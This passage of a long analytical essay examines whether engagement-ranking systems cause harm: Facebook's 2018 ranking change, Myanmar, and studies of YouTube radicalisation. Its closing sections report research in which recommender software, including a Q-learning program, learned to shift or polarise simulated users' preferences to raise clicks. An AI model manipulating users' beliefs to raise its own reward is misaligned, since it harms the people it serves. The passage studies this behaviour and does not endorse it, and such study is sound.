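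Peretti had a financial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But Facebook's analysis supported part of his complaint. In November 2018 a researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and that the same was true for 13 other popular publishers and sites. The researcher expected some publishers to exploit this. The negative comments may not have caused the clicks, though, because a shocking headline could produce both.

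Political parties told Facebook something similar. In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers described a Polish party whose social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that they felt trapped by the platform's incentives. Parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints.

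This is the best evidence that the loop involved writers as well as readers. Each party also had reason to worry about falling behind if it alone stopped attacking its opponents. But the Polish figure was a party's estimate of its own behaviour, and politicians have an interest in blaming Facebook for their attacks. Hagey and Horwitz also report a 43% rise in the share of insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but that figure covers the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017, which would have made Spanish politics angrier anyway.

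Outside measurements give some support to the insiders. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2019 report that found the change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a later study in which political scientists compared local American party pages on Facebook with the parties' Twitter accounts. By autumn 2018, engagement with local Republican parties had risen significantly on Facebook but not on Twitter. This makes a general surge in Republican enthusiasm a less likely explanation, but Kevin Reuning, one of the researchers, said they couldn't identify the cause without access to the algorithm.

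Not every partisan publisher gained. Breitbart, a right-wing site that specialises in provocation, lost 46% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, far more than BuzzFeed or ABC News. The ranking change reduced publishers' reach generally, so a site that published angry posts could lose readers even if anger helped individual posts.

### Fixes that Facebook made and declined

Facebook changed the formula fairly quickly when it hurt the business. By April 2018, staff had found that MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India. By the end of September, they had identified 11 countries in which the feed balanced MSI with more video.

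Changes meant to reduce harm took longer. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting the spread of posts that had been reshared several times and reached people with no connection to the original author. In spring 2020 Facebook removed the downstream boost for posts about politics and health, after tests showed that this reduced false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. According to her notes, he was willing to test it but would not introduce it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that gave predicted comments and shares less weight in ranking political posts.

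The history of the "angry" reaction is similar. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that staff warned early on that the extra weight for emoji reactions might favour spam, abuse and clickbait. Facebook cut the weight of every reaction from five points to four in 2018. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and other low-quality posts, but a plan to weight the emotions differently worldwide fell through at the last minute. Facebook cut all reactions to 1.5 points in 2020, and in September of that year it cut "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Staff had asked the communications department whether a weight of zero or half a point for "angry" would be easier to defend in public.

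Reason (2021) objects that the controversy over the "angry" reaction ignored the "love" reaction, which had the same weight and about 25 times as many clicks. The objection holds for the average post. With 63 billion likes, 11 billion "love" reactions and 429 million "angry" ones a week, the original weights would give "angry" less than 2% of the points from all three. But the average doesn't show how angry reactions were distributed, and they could account for a large share of the points on a post that makes people furious. In the example above, the political post stays ahead even without any emoji points, because of its comments.

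After Facebook cut the emoji's weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active as before. Facebook changed several other weights at about the same time, so it is hard to be sure how much of the improvement came from the emoji change. Still, Facebook could apparently have avoided at least some of the harm without reducing user activity.

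One failure does seem to have surprised everyone involved. If the software flagged a post as harmful, Facebook could demote it by halving its score. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts had reached a billion. Demotion worked for ordinary posts but had almost no effect on the ones spreading fastest, because half a billion was still more than enough to put a post at the top of the feed.

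### Meta's reply and the limits of leaked evidence

The company denied that it had made the world more divided. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades, since long before social media existed. Another representative told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", because the feed had already used likes, comments and shares. The representative also said the company had tested MSI on users three times before launch. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people would find ways to exploit any optimisation, so Facebook had a team working on the problem.

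That last argument supports the company less than he intended. If exploitation is predictable, what matters is what happens after somebody reports it. Both Peretti and Facebook's own researchers had done so by late 2018, but their timing was poor. Eli Pariser, who had talked to company officials about polarisation, told The Wall Street Journal (*Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*, 2020) that a period of soul-searching after 2016 began to fade in March 2018. That month the scandal broke over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had improperly obtained users' data, and some at Facebook concluded that the press would hate them whatever they did.

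The leaked evidence also has limits. Frances Haugen, a former product manager on the team that dealt with civic harms, gave Congress and journalists more than 1,300 documents. They are not a random sample, and the public has seen only some of them. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, published a selection in batches with personal details removed. It left out two parts of a series explaining MSI because they contained sensitive information about the company. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin at the same outlet, calls the record "unfiltered, if fragmented". Many documents are proposals or personal arguments, and employees sometimes disagreed with them in the comments.

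The documents are therefore good evidence of what staff knew, what they recommended and which decisions followed, but much weaker evidence of how the feed affected politics. Experiments on users can test the feed's effects on readers more directly. However, they may miss changes in what parties and publishers write, because every group sees posts from the same supply.

In January 2018, nobody at Facebook seems to have wanted an angrier feed, and the speed with which staff set the weights suggests that few people foresaw one. By April 2020, the chief executive had heard the warnings and had a partial remedy available, but he made it conditional on engagement. Mother Jones (2020) reports, citing someone who had seen them, that internal slides showed how much reach individual publishers were expected to gain or lose under a revised algorithm. The magazine appeared in the slides and was not a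 neutral observer, but if its account is right, staff could predict at least some of the effects of a ranking change before making it.

### Myanmar before the ranking change

Myanmar's people came online suddenly after the country began to open up in 2011. By January 2018, about 20 million of its 53 million people used Facebook, roughly as many as used the internet. Phone shops often sold handsets with Facebook already installed and an account set up. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), a study that Facebook commissioned from a non-profit consultancy, describes people who relied on Facebook as their main source of information but had little practice in telling news from rumour.

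In 2017, before Facebook ranked posts by MSI, the feed these people used already relied on reactions, comments and shares to decide how high a post appeared, and an emoji reaction counted as much as five likes. Anyone arguing that ranking contributed to the violence has to rely on this older formula, and the leaked documents contain much less information about it.

### What the UN, BSR and Amnesty found

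The UN Human Rights Council set up the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar to investigate abuses there. Its *Report of the detailed findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2018) covers events in three states since 2011 and hate speech across the country. The investigators compiled hundreds of accounts of killings, gang rapes and burned villages. These accounts were strong evidence of what soldiers had done, but a witness to an attack usually can't know what had appeared in the attackers' feeds.

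The mission's language about Facebook became more careful over time. The Independent reported that in March 2018 the mission's chairman, Marzuki Darusman, told reporters the site had "substantively contributed" to the level of conflict. TIME used a stronger phrase in its headline, *U.N. Fact Finders Say Facebook Played a ‘Determining’ Role in Violence*. The written report in August called the role of social media "significant" and Facebook "a useful instrument" for people spreading hate. The mission called Facebook's response slow and ineffective, but said that investigators still needed to examine how far posts had led to violence. It also regretted that Facebook would not provide figures on hate speech in Myanmar. Euronews (2018) notes that the mission accused the civilian government of contributing to atrocity crimes, mainly by letting hate speech thrive, destroying documents and failing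 to protect minorities.

BSR worked from May to September 2018, consulting around 60 people, mostly on two visits to Myanmar, and interviewing Facebook employees. Facebook paid for the work, but BSR kept control of the text. UN principles on business distinguish between companies that cause harm, companies that contribute to it and companies linked to it through their products. On security, BSR put Facebook in the last and mildest of these categories because users, not the company, had posted the threats and incitement. It added that the relationship between posts and offline harm was "not fully understood".

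That classification depends on treating the feed as a place where people post things, and it largely ignores what Facebook does with the posts. If ranking software showed a hateful post to a million people who had not asked for it, "linked" would understate the company's role. BSR didn't have the data to rule this out. It recommended that Facebook research how hate speech spreads in Myanmar, which would have been a natural starting point for judging the company's responsibility.

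In *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) acknowledged for Facebook that the company had not done enough before 2018 to stop people from using its platform to incite violence. Newspapers reported this as a confession. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) calls the study "anodyne" and argues that its actual findings give a different impression.

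Amnesty International's 2022 report, *The Social Atrocity*, went further than both earlier investigations, concluding that Facebook had contributed to the abuses because its algorithms actively promoted anti-Rohingya content. Amnesty's researchers interviewed Rohingya refugees and former Facebook staff, and also had Haugen's documents, which the earlier investigations did not. One document concerned a video featuring Wirathu, a monk notorious for anti-Muslim speeches. More than 70% of the video's views came from "chaining", in which the software plays or suggests another video after the one a user chose. This is direct evidence of amplification, because most viewers had not looked for the video. But it covers only one video and one feature, so it cannot show how much hateful material in the main feed reached people because of ranking, or what viewers did after watching.

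### The feed, the army and the moderators

Some of the hatred on Facebook came from a deliberate campaign. An October 2018 New York Times report, as summarised by Transcend, found that Myanmar's military had spent years using the site to spread propaganda and false news. Facebook banned 20 military individuals and organisations in August 2018. It later gave preserved data to UN investigators, who published an analysis in 2024 connecting a covert network of pages to the army. The people who wrote these posts intended harm, so Myanmar is a poor example of an outcome that nobody chose. The army would have had followers even if the feed had shown the newest posts first.

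Weak moderation let both the army's posts and other users' posts stay up. Organisations in Myanmar had been warning Facebook since 2012, according to BSR. Facebook had no office or staff in the country, and some local groups felt it had left them to find dangerous posts. By November 2018 it had hired 99 reviewers who spoke the country's languages, or about one for every 200,000 users. Facebook found only 13% of the hate speech it acted on in the last quarter of 2017 before anyone reported it, compared with 63% in the third quarter of 2018. Both percentages leave out the hate speech it missed. Software had particular difficulty with Burmese posts because most people typed them in a non-standard encoding called Zawgyi.

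How much the ranking added is still unknown. To measure it, researchers would need to know how many people saw hateful posts in 2016 and 2017, and how many would have seen them in a feed without ranking. Facebook might be able to reconstruct the first number, but the second is harder to estimate. Counting reshares would not be enough, because most users in Myanmar copied and pasted posts instead of pressing the share button. Many rumours also spread through Messenger and secret groups, where News Feed ranking mattered less or not at all.

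Even complete figures on views would not show whether reading the posts led to violence. Soldiers under orders could have burned villages without ever seeing Facebook. Facebook could more plausibly have increased public support for the campaign or encouraged civilians to join in, but no study has measured either effect. Researchers would have to separate Facebook's influence from that of decades of discrimination, sermons, state media and the army's own propaganda, and they have no similar country without Facebook for comparison.

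Courts have not settled whether Facebook's feed contributed to the violence. Rohingya refugees sued Meta in California in 2021 for $150 billion, but a federal judge dismissed the claim because it came too late, without ruling on the feed's role. In January 2025 a Rohingya refugee asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate whether Meta had misled investors about its role in the violence. The International Court of Justice heard the Gambia's genocide case against Myanmar in January 2026, but the judges do not have to decide what Facebook's software did.

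The generals could have stopped the campaign. Facebook's managers did not have that power, but they could have hired Burmese speakers years earlier and changed the ranking in Myanmar alone. By April 2020, when Zuckerberg declined to remove the downstream boost more widely, Facebook was already making similar changes in Myanmar and Ethiopia.

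## YouTube's recommendations and the claim that they radicalise viewers

Nobody has measured how far Facebook's ranking changed people's views in Myanmar. Researchers have come closer to measuring this kind of effect on YouTube, where critics say recommendations lead viewers to extremism one video at a time. The American think tank Brookings says around 70% of YouTube views come from recommendations, so even a slight bias in them could affect many people.

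### The rabbit hole

In *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*, Tufekci (2018) reported that after she watched videos of Donald Trump's rallies for an article during the 2016 election campaign, YouTube began to recommend white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. She opened a second account to watch videos of Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders, and YouTube soon recommended videos claiming that the US government was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. Videos about vegetarianism led to videos about veganism, and videos about jogging led to ones about ultramarathons.

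Her explanation was an amplifying loop. YouTube sells advertising, so it earns more the longer people watch, and its software recommends whatever keeps them watching. She suspected that this tends to be a little more extreme than what they started with. Viewers then get used to it and want something more extreme still, much as diners might if a restaurant kept serving sweeter and fattier food. She added that no group of engineers had planned this, so if she was right, it was a clear case of harm that nobody chose.

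For the loop to work, recommendations have to become more extreme, and watching them has to change what people want or believe. Tufekci tested only the recommendations. Morris (2018), in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, called her test unscientific, though he noted that a Wall Street Journal investigation had reached similar conclusions. One person with two accounts can show that a path to extreme videos exists, but not how many viewers follow it. It is a separate question whether the software would learn to change people's tastes because doing so is rewarded.

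### From clicks to viewing time to surveys

YouTube's early suggestions favoured videos that attracted clicks, which rewarded misleading titles and suggestive thumbnails. In March 2012 the company changed its suggested videos to favour viewing time, and later did the same for search results. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube explained that it now favoured videos that increased viewing "not only on the next view, but also successive views thereafter". Cristos Goodrow, who had spent more than a decade building the recommendation system, wrote for YouTube in 2021 that views had immediately fallen by 20%. The company accepted the loss because it considered viewing time a better sign of what people valued.

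Viewing time was also an imperfect proxy, since people regret some of what they watch. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction". The company asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". A model trained on these ratings predicts the ratings other viewers would have given. Beaupré, a YouTube official quoted by Search Engine Journal in 2025, still described satisfaction as part of the system.

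If this account is right, Tufekci's description of the objective was about two years out of date. Mozilla, the non-profit foundation behind the Firefox browser, doubts that YouTube puts satisfaction first, and cites a 2019 paper in which Google engineers described balancing it against engagement. Both could be right, because a ranking score can include satisfaction and still weight viewing time heavily. YouTube's public explanations do not give the weights.

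Goodrow acknowledged that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. Even with a perfect measure of satisfaction, a system that recommends what satisfies viewers may harm them or other people. YouTube's next change therefore overrode what some viewers wanted.

### The 2019 demotion of borderline videos

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos containing harmful misinformation, such as fake miracle cures. Human evaluators rated a sample of videos, and software trained on their ratings judged the rest. The change would start in the United States, and the company expected it to affect less than 1% of the content on the site. The videos remained available and could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers.

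The figures for how far viewing fell come from YouTube itself. Its *Our ongoing work to tackle hate*, published in June 2019, reported that American viewing of these videos from recommendations had fallen by over 50%. *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* raised the figure to 70% that December, after more than 30 changes. The second figure compares four weeks in September and October with the start of the year. It covers only recommendations to people who did not subscribe to the channel, so it leaves out viewing by people whom earlier recommendations had led to subscribe. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) cites independent simulations, run during and after 2019, in which problematic videos became rarer among YouTube's recommendations, though a viewer could still reach them.

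Goodrow also reported that when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, total viewing time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. This is some evidence against Tufekci's theory that sensational videos keep people watching. But tabloid videos differ from extremist ones, and a total across all viewers could hide a small group who watched much more because of extreme material.

YouTube's changes of objective resemble Neth's "chill optimization", because the company revised each proxy after noticing its faults. The company could correct its system throughout. It announced the demotion less than a year after Tufekci's article, but nearly seven years after it began to favour viewing time.

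### Commenters who moved towards the Alt-right

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) was the first large study to look for a path to extremism, and it followed people who wrote comments. The researchers collected 72 million comments from 349 channels and sorted the political channels into three groups. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consisted of academics and podcast hosts who discussed subjects such as race and IQ. "Alt-lite" channels flirted with white supremacist ideas but denied holding them, while "Alt-right" channels promoted ideas such as a whites-only state. The researchers added mainstream and alternative media channels for comparison.

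The researchers took people who had commented only on the two milder groups' videos in 2017 and looked for them again in 2018. Of those they could still follow, about 12% had commented on an Alt-right video, compared with roughly 5% of people who had commented only on media channels. About 40% of the people who commented on Alt-right videos in 2018 had previously commented only on the milder groups' videos. Commenting on a video is not the same as agreeing with it, but only five of the 900 comments the researchers read seemed critical of the video.

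Many people did move towards more extreme channels, but the comments do not show why. Hosts appeared on one another's programmes, which could have introduced their audiences to new channels without algorithmic recommendations, and some people may have changed their views for reasons unrelated to YouTube. An appendix also reports movement from Alt-right channels to the milder groups and the media.

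To examine the software, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated a viewer who followed them at random. Starting from an Alt-lite channel and following five recommended channels, the simulated viewer came across an Alt-right channel about once in 25 attempts. With recommended videos, which people see far more often, it happened about once in 2,000. The researchers warned against strong conclusions because they had collected the recommendations without logging in, so none were personalised. YouTube had also begun its demotion four months before they started.

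Other early audits also left out viewing history, so they could not test a loop that works through it. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (2022), by Haroon and colleagues, describes two that used bots and found that 5% and 16% of paths led from moderate channels to extreme ones. A third, by Ledwich and Zaitsev in 2019, found that YouTube favoured mainstream media over fringe channels, according to *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026). To account for viewing history, Haroon and his colleagues trained 100,000 bots to resemble users with different politics. They concluded that YouTube directed right-wing users to extreme videos, though the increase in extremity from one video to the next was small.

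### What real viewers watched

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2020), by Homa Hosseinmardi and co-authors, used the browsing records of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. The study is especially useful because three of those four years came before the demotion. News made up 11% of what people watched on YouTube, and most of it came from mainstream sources. The audience for "anti-woke" channels, a category that overlaps with the two milder groups above, grew in size and viewing time. But on average, people did not watch more radical videos as a session went on, and those who watched them also tended to visit websites with similar content. Browsing records like these show what people opened, but not what YouTube recommended.

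Chen and colleagues had 1,181 Americans install a browser extension that recorded the videos they watched and the recommendations beside them from July to December 2020. Only 15% of participants watched anything from an "alternative" channel, a broad category that included Joe Rogan's podcast, and 6% watched anything from an extremist one. 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels.

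The researchers also gave "rabbit hole" a testable definition, with four conditions that each narrow the one before.

| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Participant followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| It was a more extreme type of channel than the one they were watching | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| They did not subscribe to it | 0.02% | 4.7% |
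| They did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

The experience was rare as a share of visits, at one in 10,000, but much less rare as a share of people, at 3%. If the same share applied to YouTube's roughly 250 million American users, over 7 million of them would have had such an experience within about five months. Most would have seen only a video or two, however, and watching a video does not mean adopting its views.

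Most viewing of these channels came from people who already subscribed to them or to similar ones, and about half of all visits came from links outside YouTube. People who had scored high on hostility to women in a 2018 survey watched much more. Chen and colleagues concluded that resentful people were mostly seeking out the videos. The survey came before the viewing they recorded, so that viewing cannot have caused the resentment. Earlier viewing might have, and the researchers suggest that YouTube may have radicalised susceptible people before 2019. Recommendations made years earlier could have created the demand reflected in people's subscriptions in 2020.

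### Bots that copied real viewers

Isolating the effect of recommendations requires knowing what the same person would have watched without them. To estimate this, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, gave several bots the same viewing history. They chose 125 histories, recorded from October 2021 to December 2022, from a panel of 87,988 Americans, and deliberately included many from heavy viewers of far-right channels.

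For each history, four bots logged in and watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. Another always clicked the top recommendation beside the video, a third clicked one of those recommendations at random, and the fourth picked at random from the homepage. Using a score for how partisan each channel was, the researchers calculated

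preference = partisanship of the person's videos − partisanship of the bot's videos.

The result was positive for all three rules, meaning that people watched more partisan videos than the recommendations alone would have supplied. The gap was small for people who watched centrist channels and widened with the amount of far-right material in their viewing history. The bots' videos also did not become more partisan as the bots kept watching.

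In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Within about 30 videos, the recommendations beside each video looked like those of a centrist viewer. The homepage changed more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after the bots had watched 90 moderate ones.

This is strong evidence that YouTube was not leading passive viewers to extreme videos in 2023, but weaker evidence about viewers who choose what to watch. If three of 30 recommendations are far-right, a bot clicking at random will usually miss them, while an interested viewer can pick one every time and so cause the software to recommend more. Random clicking leaves out this effect of viewers' choices on later recommendations, which Tufekci thought was much of the danger. Attributing the person's later choices to "preference" also assumes that YouTube had no influence on them, although the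 person was using the real site and could see its recommendations.

### Experiments with slanted recommendations

Viewing records cannot show whether videos change people's opinions. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this on a site they built to look like YouTube. In three experiments with about 2,500 Americans each, participants watched up to five videos on gun control or the minimum wage, choosing each next video from four real YouTube recommendations. A "balanced" list had two videos from each side, while a "slanted" list had three from the same side as the last video and one from the other.

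The slanted lists changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. They raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered it by 12 points for conservatives. On an opinion scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the experiments could reliably detect changes of 0.02 to 0.04. The lists moved conservatives by 0.03 and some moderates by 0.05 in one experiment, but nearly all the other effects on opinion were indistinguishable from zero.

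Those experiments tested the effect of one-sided videos rather than a "rabbit hole" of increasingly extreme ones, because real YouTube recommendations did not become more extreme from one video to the next. In a fourth experiment, the researchers therefore showed some participants increasingly extreme videos about the minimum wage and others videos that stayed equally extreme throughout. Across all four experiments, with 8,883 participants in total, they found no substantial polarising effect.

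The average session lasted 23 minutes, which is long for an experiment of this kind but short compared with years of watching YouTube. In an invented example, suppose each session shifts someone's opinion by s = 0.005, too little for these experiments to detect, and a fraction g = 0.98 of any accumulated shift lasts until the next session. The total shift, T = s/(1 − g), then approaches 0.005/0.02 = 0.25, a quarter of the whole scale. If only half of the shift lasts, the total never exceeds 0.01. The experiments cannot distinguish these cases because they measured opinions straight after viewing. A longer experiment by Haroon and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues describe, prompted more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users to watch more balanced news. It changed what they watched but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

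The choice of topics matters too. For ethical reasons, the researchers avoided white nationalism and vaccine scepticism, two of the topics that had worried Tufekci. People's views may be harder to change on gun control, where they have heard the arguments many times, than on a conspiracy theory that is new to them.

These studies conflict less than the public argument about them suggests. Horta Ribeiro and his co-authors tracked users and found that some moved towards more extreme channels, while most of the later work examined recommendations and found that they did little to push viewers that way. Both findings could be true if viewers moved mainly for other reasons, or if YouTube removed most of the push in 2019. Researchers cannot rebuild the older system to test this. The browsing records from before 2019 make mass radicalisation by recommendation unlikely, but they do not rule out an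 effect on a small, susceptible group.

### Short-video feeds

Most of this evidence concerns people at a desktop computer choosing from a list. On TikTok and YouTube Shorts, the next video starts when the viewer swipes. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) reports that Shorts has over 2 billion logged-in users a month. Subscriptions and outside links, which explained most extremist viewing in 2020, probably matter less in these feeds. Viewers influence the loop mainly through how long they watch before swiping. *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) isolates that signal by comparing simulated viewers who skip quickly with others who linger.

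*Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms* (2025) found that recommendations on Shorts moved towards highly engaging videos sooner and more strongly than those for ordinary YouTube videos. The paper calls the Shorts algorithm "much more dangerous" for this reason, but popular videos are not necessarily extreme. Earlier research cited in *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* found that Shorts tends to favour viral or emotional videos over serious subjects such as politics. This could leave people less informed without radicalising them, and might even lead some away from extremist material.

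The evidence is mixed. *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) tracks how a feed changes by comparing still images from successive videos. It cites audits in which right-leaning accounts received more radical content, as well as findings that emotionally negative videos become rarer further along a chain of recommendations. Both could be true, since they could describe different accounts or different stages of viewing.

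Researchers are now also testing polarising topics on TikTok, as in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026). That paper cites an earlier study that re-examined TikTok audits and has "Poor Reproducibility and Short-term Validity of Findings" in its title. A company can change its feed at any time without announcing it, so an audit may be out of date before anyone can repeat it.

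## Whether a recommender system learns to change its users

A complete record of YouTube's recommendations would not explain why the software made them. If a viewer's tastes changed, the recommendations might have caused the change by accident, or the software might have learned that changing tastes brought in more clicks. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that a system rewarded for clicks will tend to make its users more predictable. Kasirzadeh and Evans, in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), summarise his worry that such a system might choose posts partly for their long-term influence on what the user likes and believes. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) also lists making users more predictable as an example of manipulation.

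A recommender system guesses right more often when its users are more predictable. Suppose someone wants news on half of all evenings and comedy on the other half. A system that cannot tell which kind of evening it is will guess right half the time. If the person comes to want news on nine evenings out of ten, a system that always offers news will be right 90% of the time, though the person may enjoy those evenings no more than before. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that an audience can also become more predictable without anyone changing, if the users who are hard to predict leave.

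A preference shift is a change in what a user wants caused by what a recommender system shows them. It can be a side effect of a system that only tries to predict the next click, or it can happen because the shift itself increases clicks. Better data might fix the side effect, but it could make the shift worse if the shift increases clicks.

### Drift that nobody optimises for

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated a recommender system that keeps training on clicks its own rankings helped to produce. It served 100 users whose preferences never changed. Each user picked the item with the highest value of

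expected enjoyment × n^(−0.8),

where n is the item's position in the list. Second place therefore counts for 57% of first place. An item with an expected enjoyment of 0.30 at the top of the list beats one with 0.50 just below it, because 0.50 × 0.57 is less than 0.29. The software then treats the click as evidence of the user's taste and ranks similar items higher next time.

The simulation compared several common ways of ranking items, such as by popularity or friends' choices, with a random order and an ideal ranking based on each user's true enjoyment. The researchers measured how alike users had become by pairing each user with the most similar other user and calculating what share of the pair's combined items both had chosen. When the software trained only once, users' choices became slightly more alike and then returned to the level seen under the ideal ranking. When it retrained in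 every round, all the methods except random order made users more alike than the ideal ranking did, and the gap kept growing without any matching gain in enjoyment. Users who got less enjoyment also tended to make choices closer to those of the user they were paired with.

People's preferences were assumed to stay fixed, but a researcher with only the click records might still have concluded that their tastes were converging. This is a reason for caution about any study that infers preferences from viewing.

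The software mistakenly treats users' responses to its own ranking as free choices. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) illustrates this with a toy film recommender that wrongly infers that two users have the same tastes, whereas one that recommends films at random does not. The paper proposes estimating how users would rate a film if the system had recommended it regardless of their earlier ratings. In a preliminary trial, Chaney and her co-authors found that weighting some of the data more heavily could both raise enjoyment and reduce the convergence, so companies have a commercial reason to fix this kind of drift.

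*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulates users whose preferences also change. A user's interest in an item is a number μ, and the chance of a click is 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). For some items, a click raises μ by a small amount δ, and seeing the item without clicking lowers μ by δ. At μ = 0, the two outcomes are equally likely. At μ = 1, the chance of a click is 73%, so μ rises by an average of 0.73δ − 0.27δ, or 0.46δ, each time the user sees the item. Mild interest therefore tends to grow, and so does mild dislike.

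Jiang and her co-authors proved that if the push away from the middle never fades and each step is limited in size, interest in an item that the system keeps showing will almost surely grow without limit in one direction or the other. A simpler version of their model makes the link with gain clear:

next interest = (1 + k) × present interest + b.

The gain is 1 + k. Interest normally grows exponentially if k is above 0 and settles at a fixed level if the gain is between −1 and 1. The proof does not establish which case describes real people, who get bored. The researchers acknowledge that interests are hidden and that studying the process in practice would require a good way to measure them.

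The paper also compared five recommenders, each showing five of 100 items at a time for 5,000 steps. Users' interests shifted slowly even when the system chose items at random. Two standard learning methods shifted them faster, and a system with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests shifted them faster still. The best remedies were showing some items at random throughout and constantly adding new ones.

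In that simulation, the system that changed its user most, and by far the fastest, ranked items by how much a click would increase the user's interest in them, instead of by how much the user already liked them. This ranking also maximised clicks in the long run.

### When changing a user pays

A short-sighted system maximises the response to its next recommendation, while a long-horizon system maximises the total response over many recommendations. Long-horizon systems usually use reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that the pricing programs used.

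The difference matters when a recommendation changes how the user will respond later. Suppose a system can show item A, which has a 50% chance of a click every time and changes nothing, or item B, which has a 30% chance at first. Each showing of B raises its chance by 10 percentage points, up to 90%. (The numbers are invented.)

| Showings | A: total expected clicks | B: chance of a click at this showing | B: total expected clicks |
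|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 30% | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 40% | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 50% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 60% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 70% | 2.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 80% | 3.3 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 90% | 4.2 |

A short-sighted system compares A's 50% chance of a click with B's 30% and shows A every time. Over four showings, A is also the right choice for a system with a long horizon. The items tie at five showings, and B gets more clicks in total from six onwards. Showing B loses 0.3 clicks relative to A over the first two showings and makes them up by the fifth.

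Many long-horizon systems have no fixed end point and use a discount factor instead, as the pricing programs did. If the showings never end, B is the better choice when the discount factor is above about 0.69. The pricing programs used 0.95.

The shift in this example is not necessarily bad. Item B could be opera, which many people enjoy only after some practice, or conspiracy videos. The click totals are the same either way, so a system that maximises clicks would treat the two the same.

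A short-sighted system can also end up showing B if it sometimes picks items at random. Three chance showings raise B to 60%, after which even a system that considers only the next click will choose it. This may be why interests changed faster in the simulation by Jiang and colleagues when a little random error was added to the most accurate short-sighted system. A short-sighted system can therefore shift users' preferences even though it has no incentive to do so.

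### Simulated users who become polarised

Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term "user tampering" for a system that learns to manipulate users' opinions because this increases their later engagement. They analyse this with a causal influence diagram, which uses arrows to show what affects what. Recommendations affect opinions, opinions affect later clicks, and clicks are the system's reward, so influencing opinions can increase the reward.

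The recommender system never observes users' opinions directly. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob both click on three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. Their click records are identical, but Alice is more likely to read the next article about national politics. Deleting opinions from the system's data would therefore not remove them from the causal path between its recommendations and users' clicks.

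The two researchers then trained a Q-learning program to recommend political content to simulated users. Without being told to, it consistently learned to polarise them with its early recommendations, after which it could more reliably get clicks with content that matched their new views. The researchers had designed the users so that recommendations could polarise them. The simulation therefore shows that a standard program will find such an opportunity if it exists, but does not show how often it exists in real life. Like the pricing programs, the recommender falls well short of deliberate agency.

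### Estimating a shift before release

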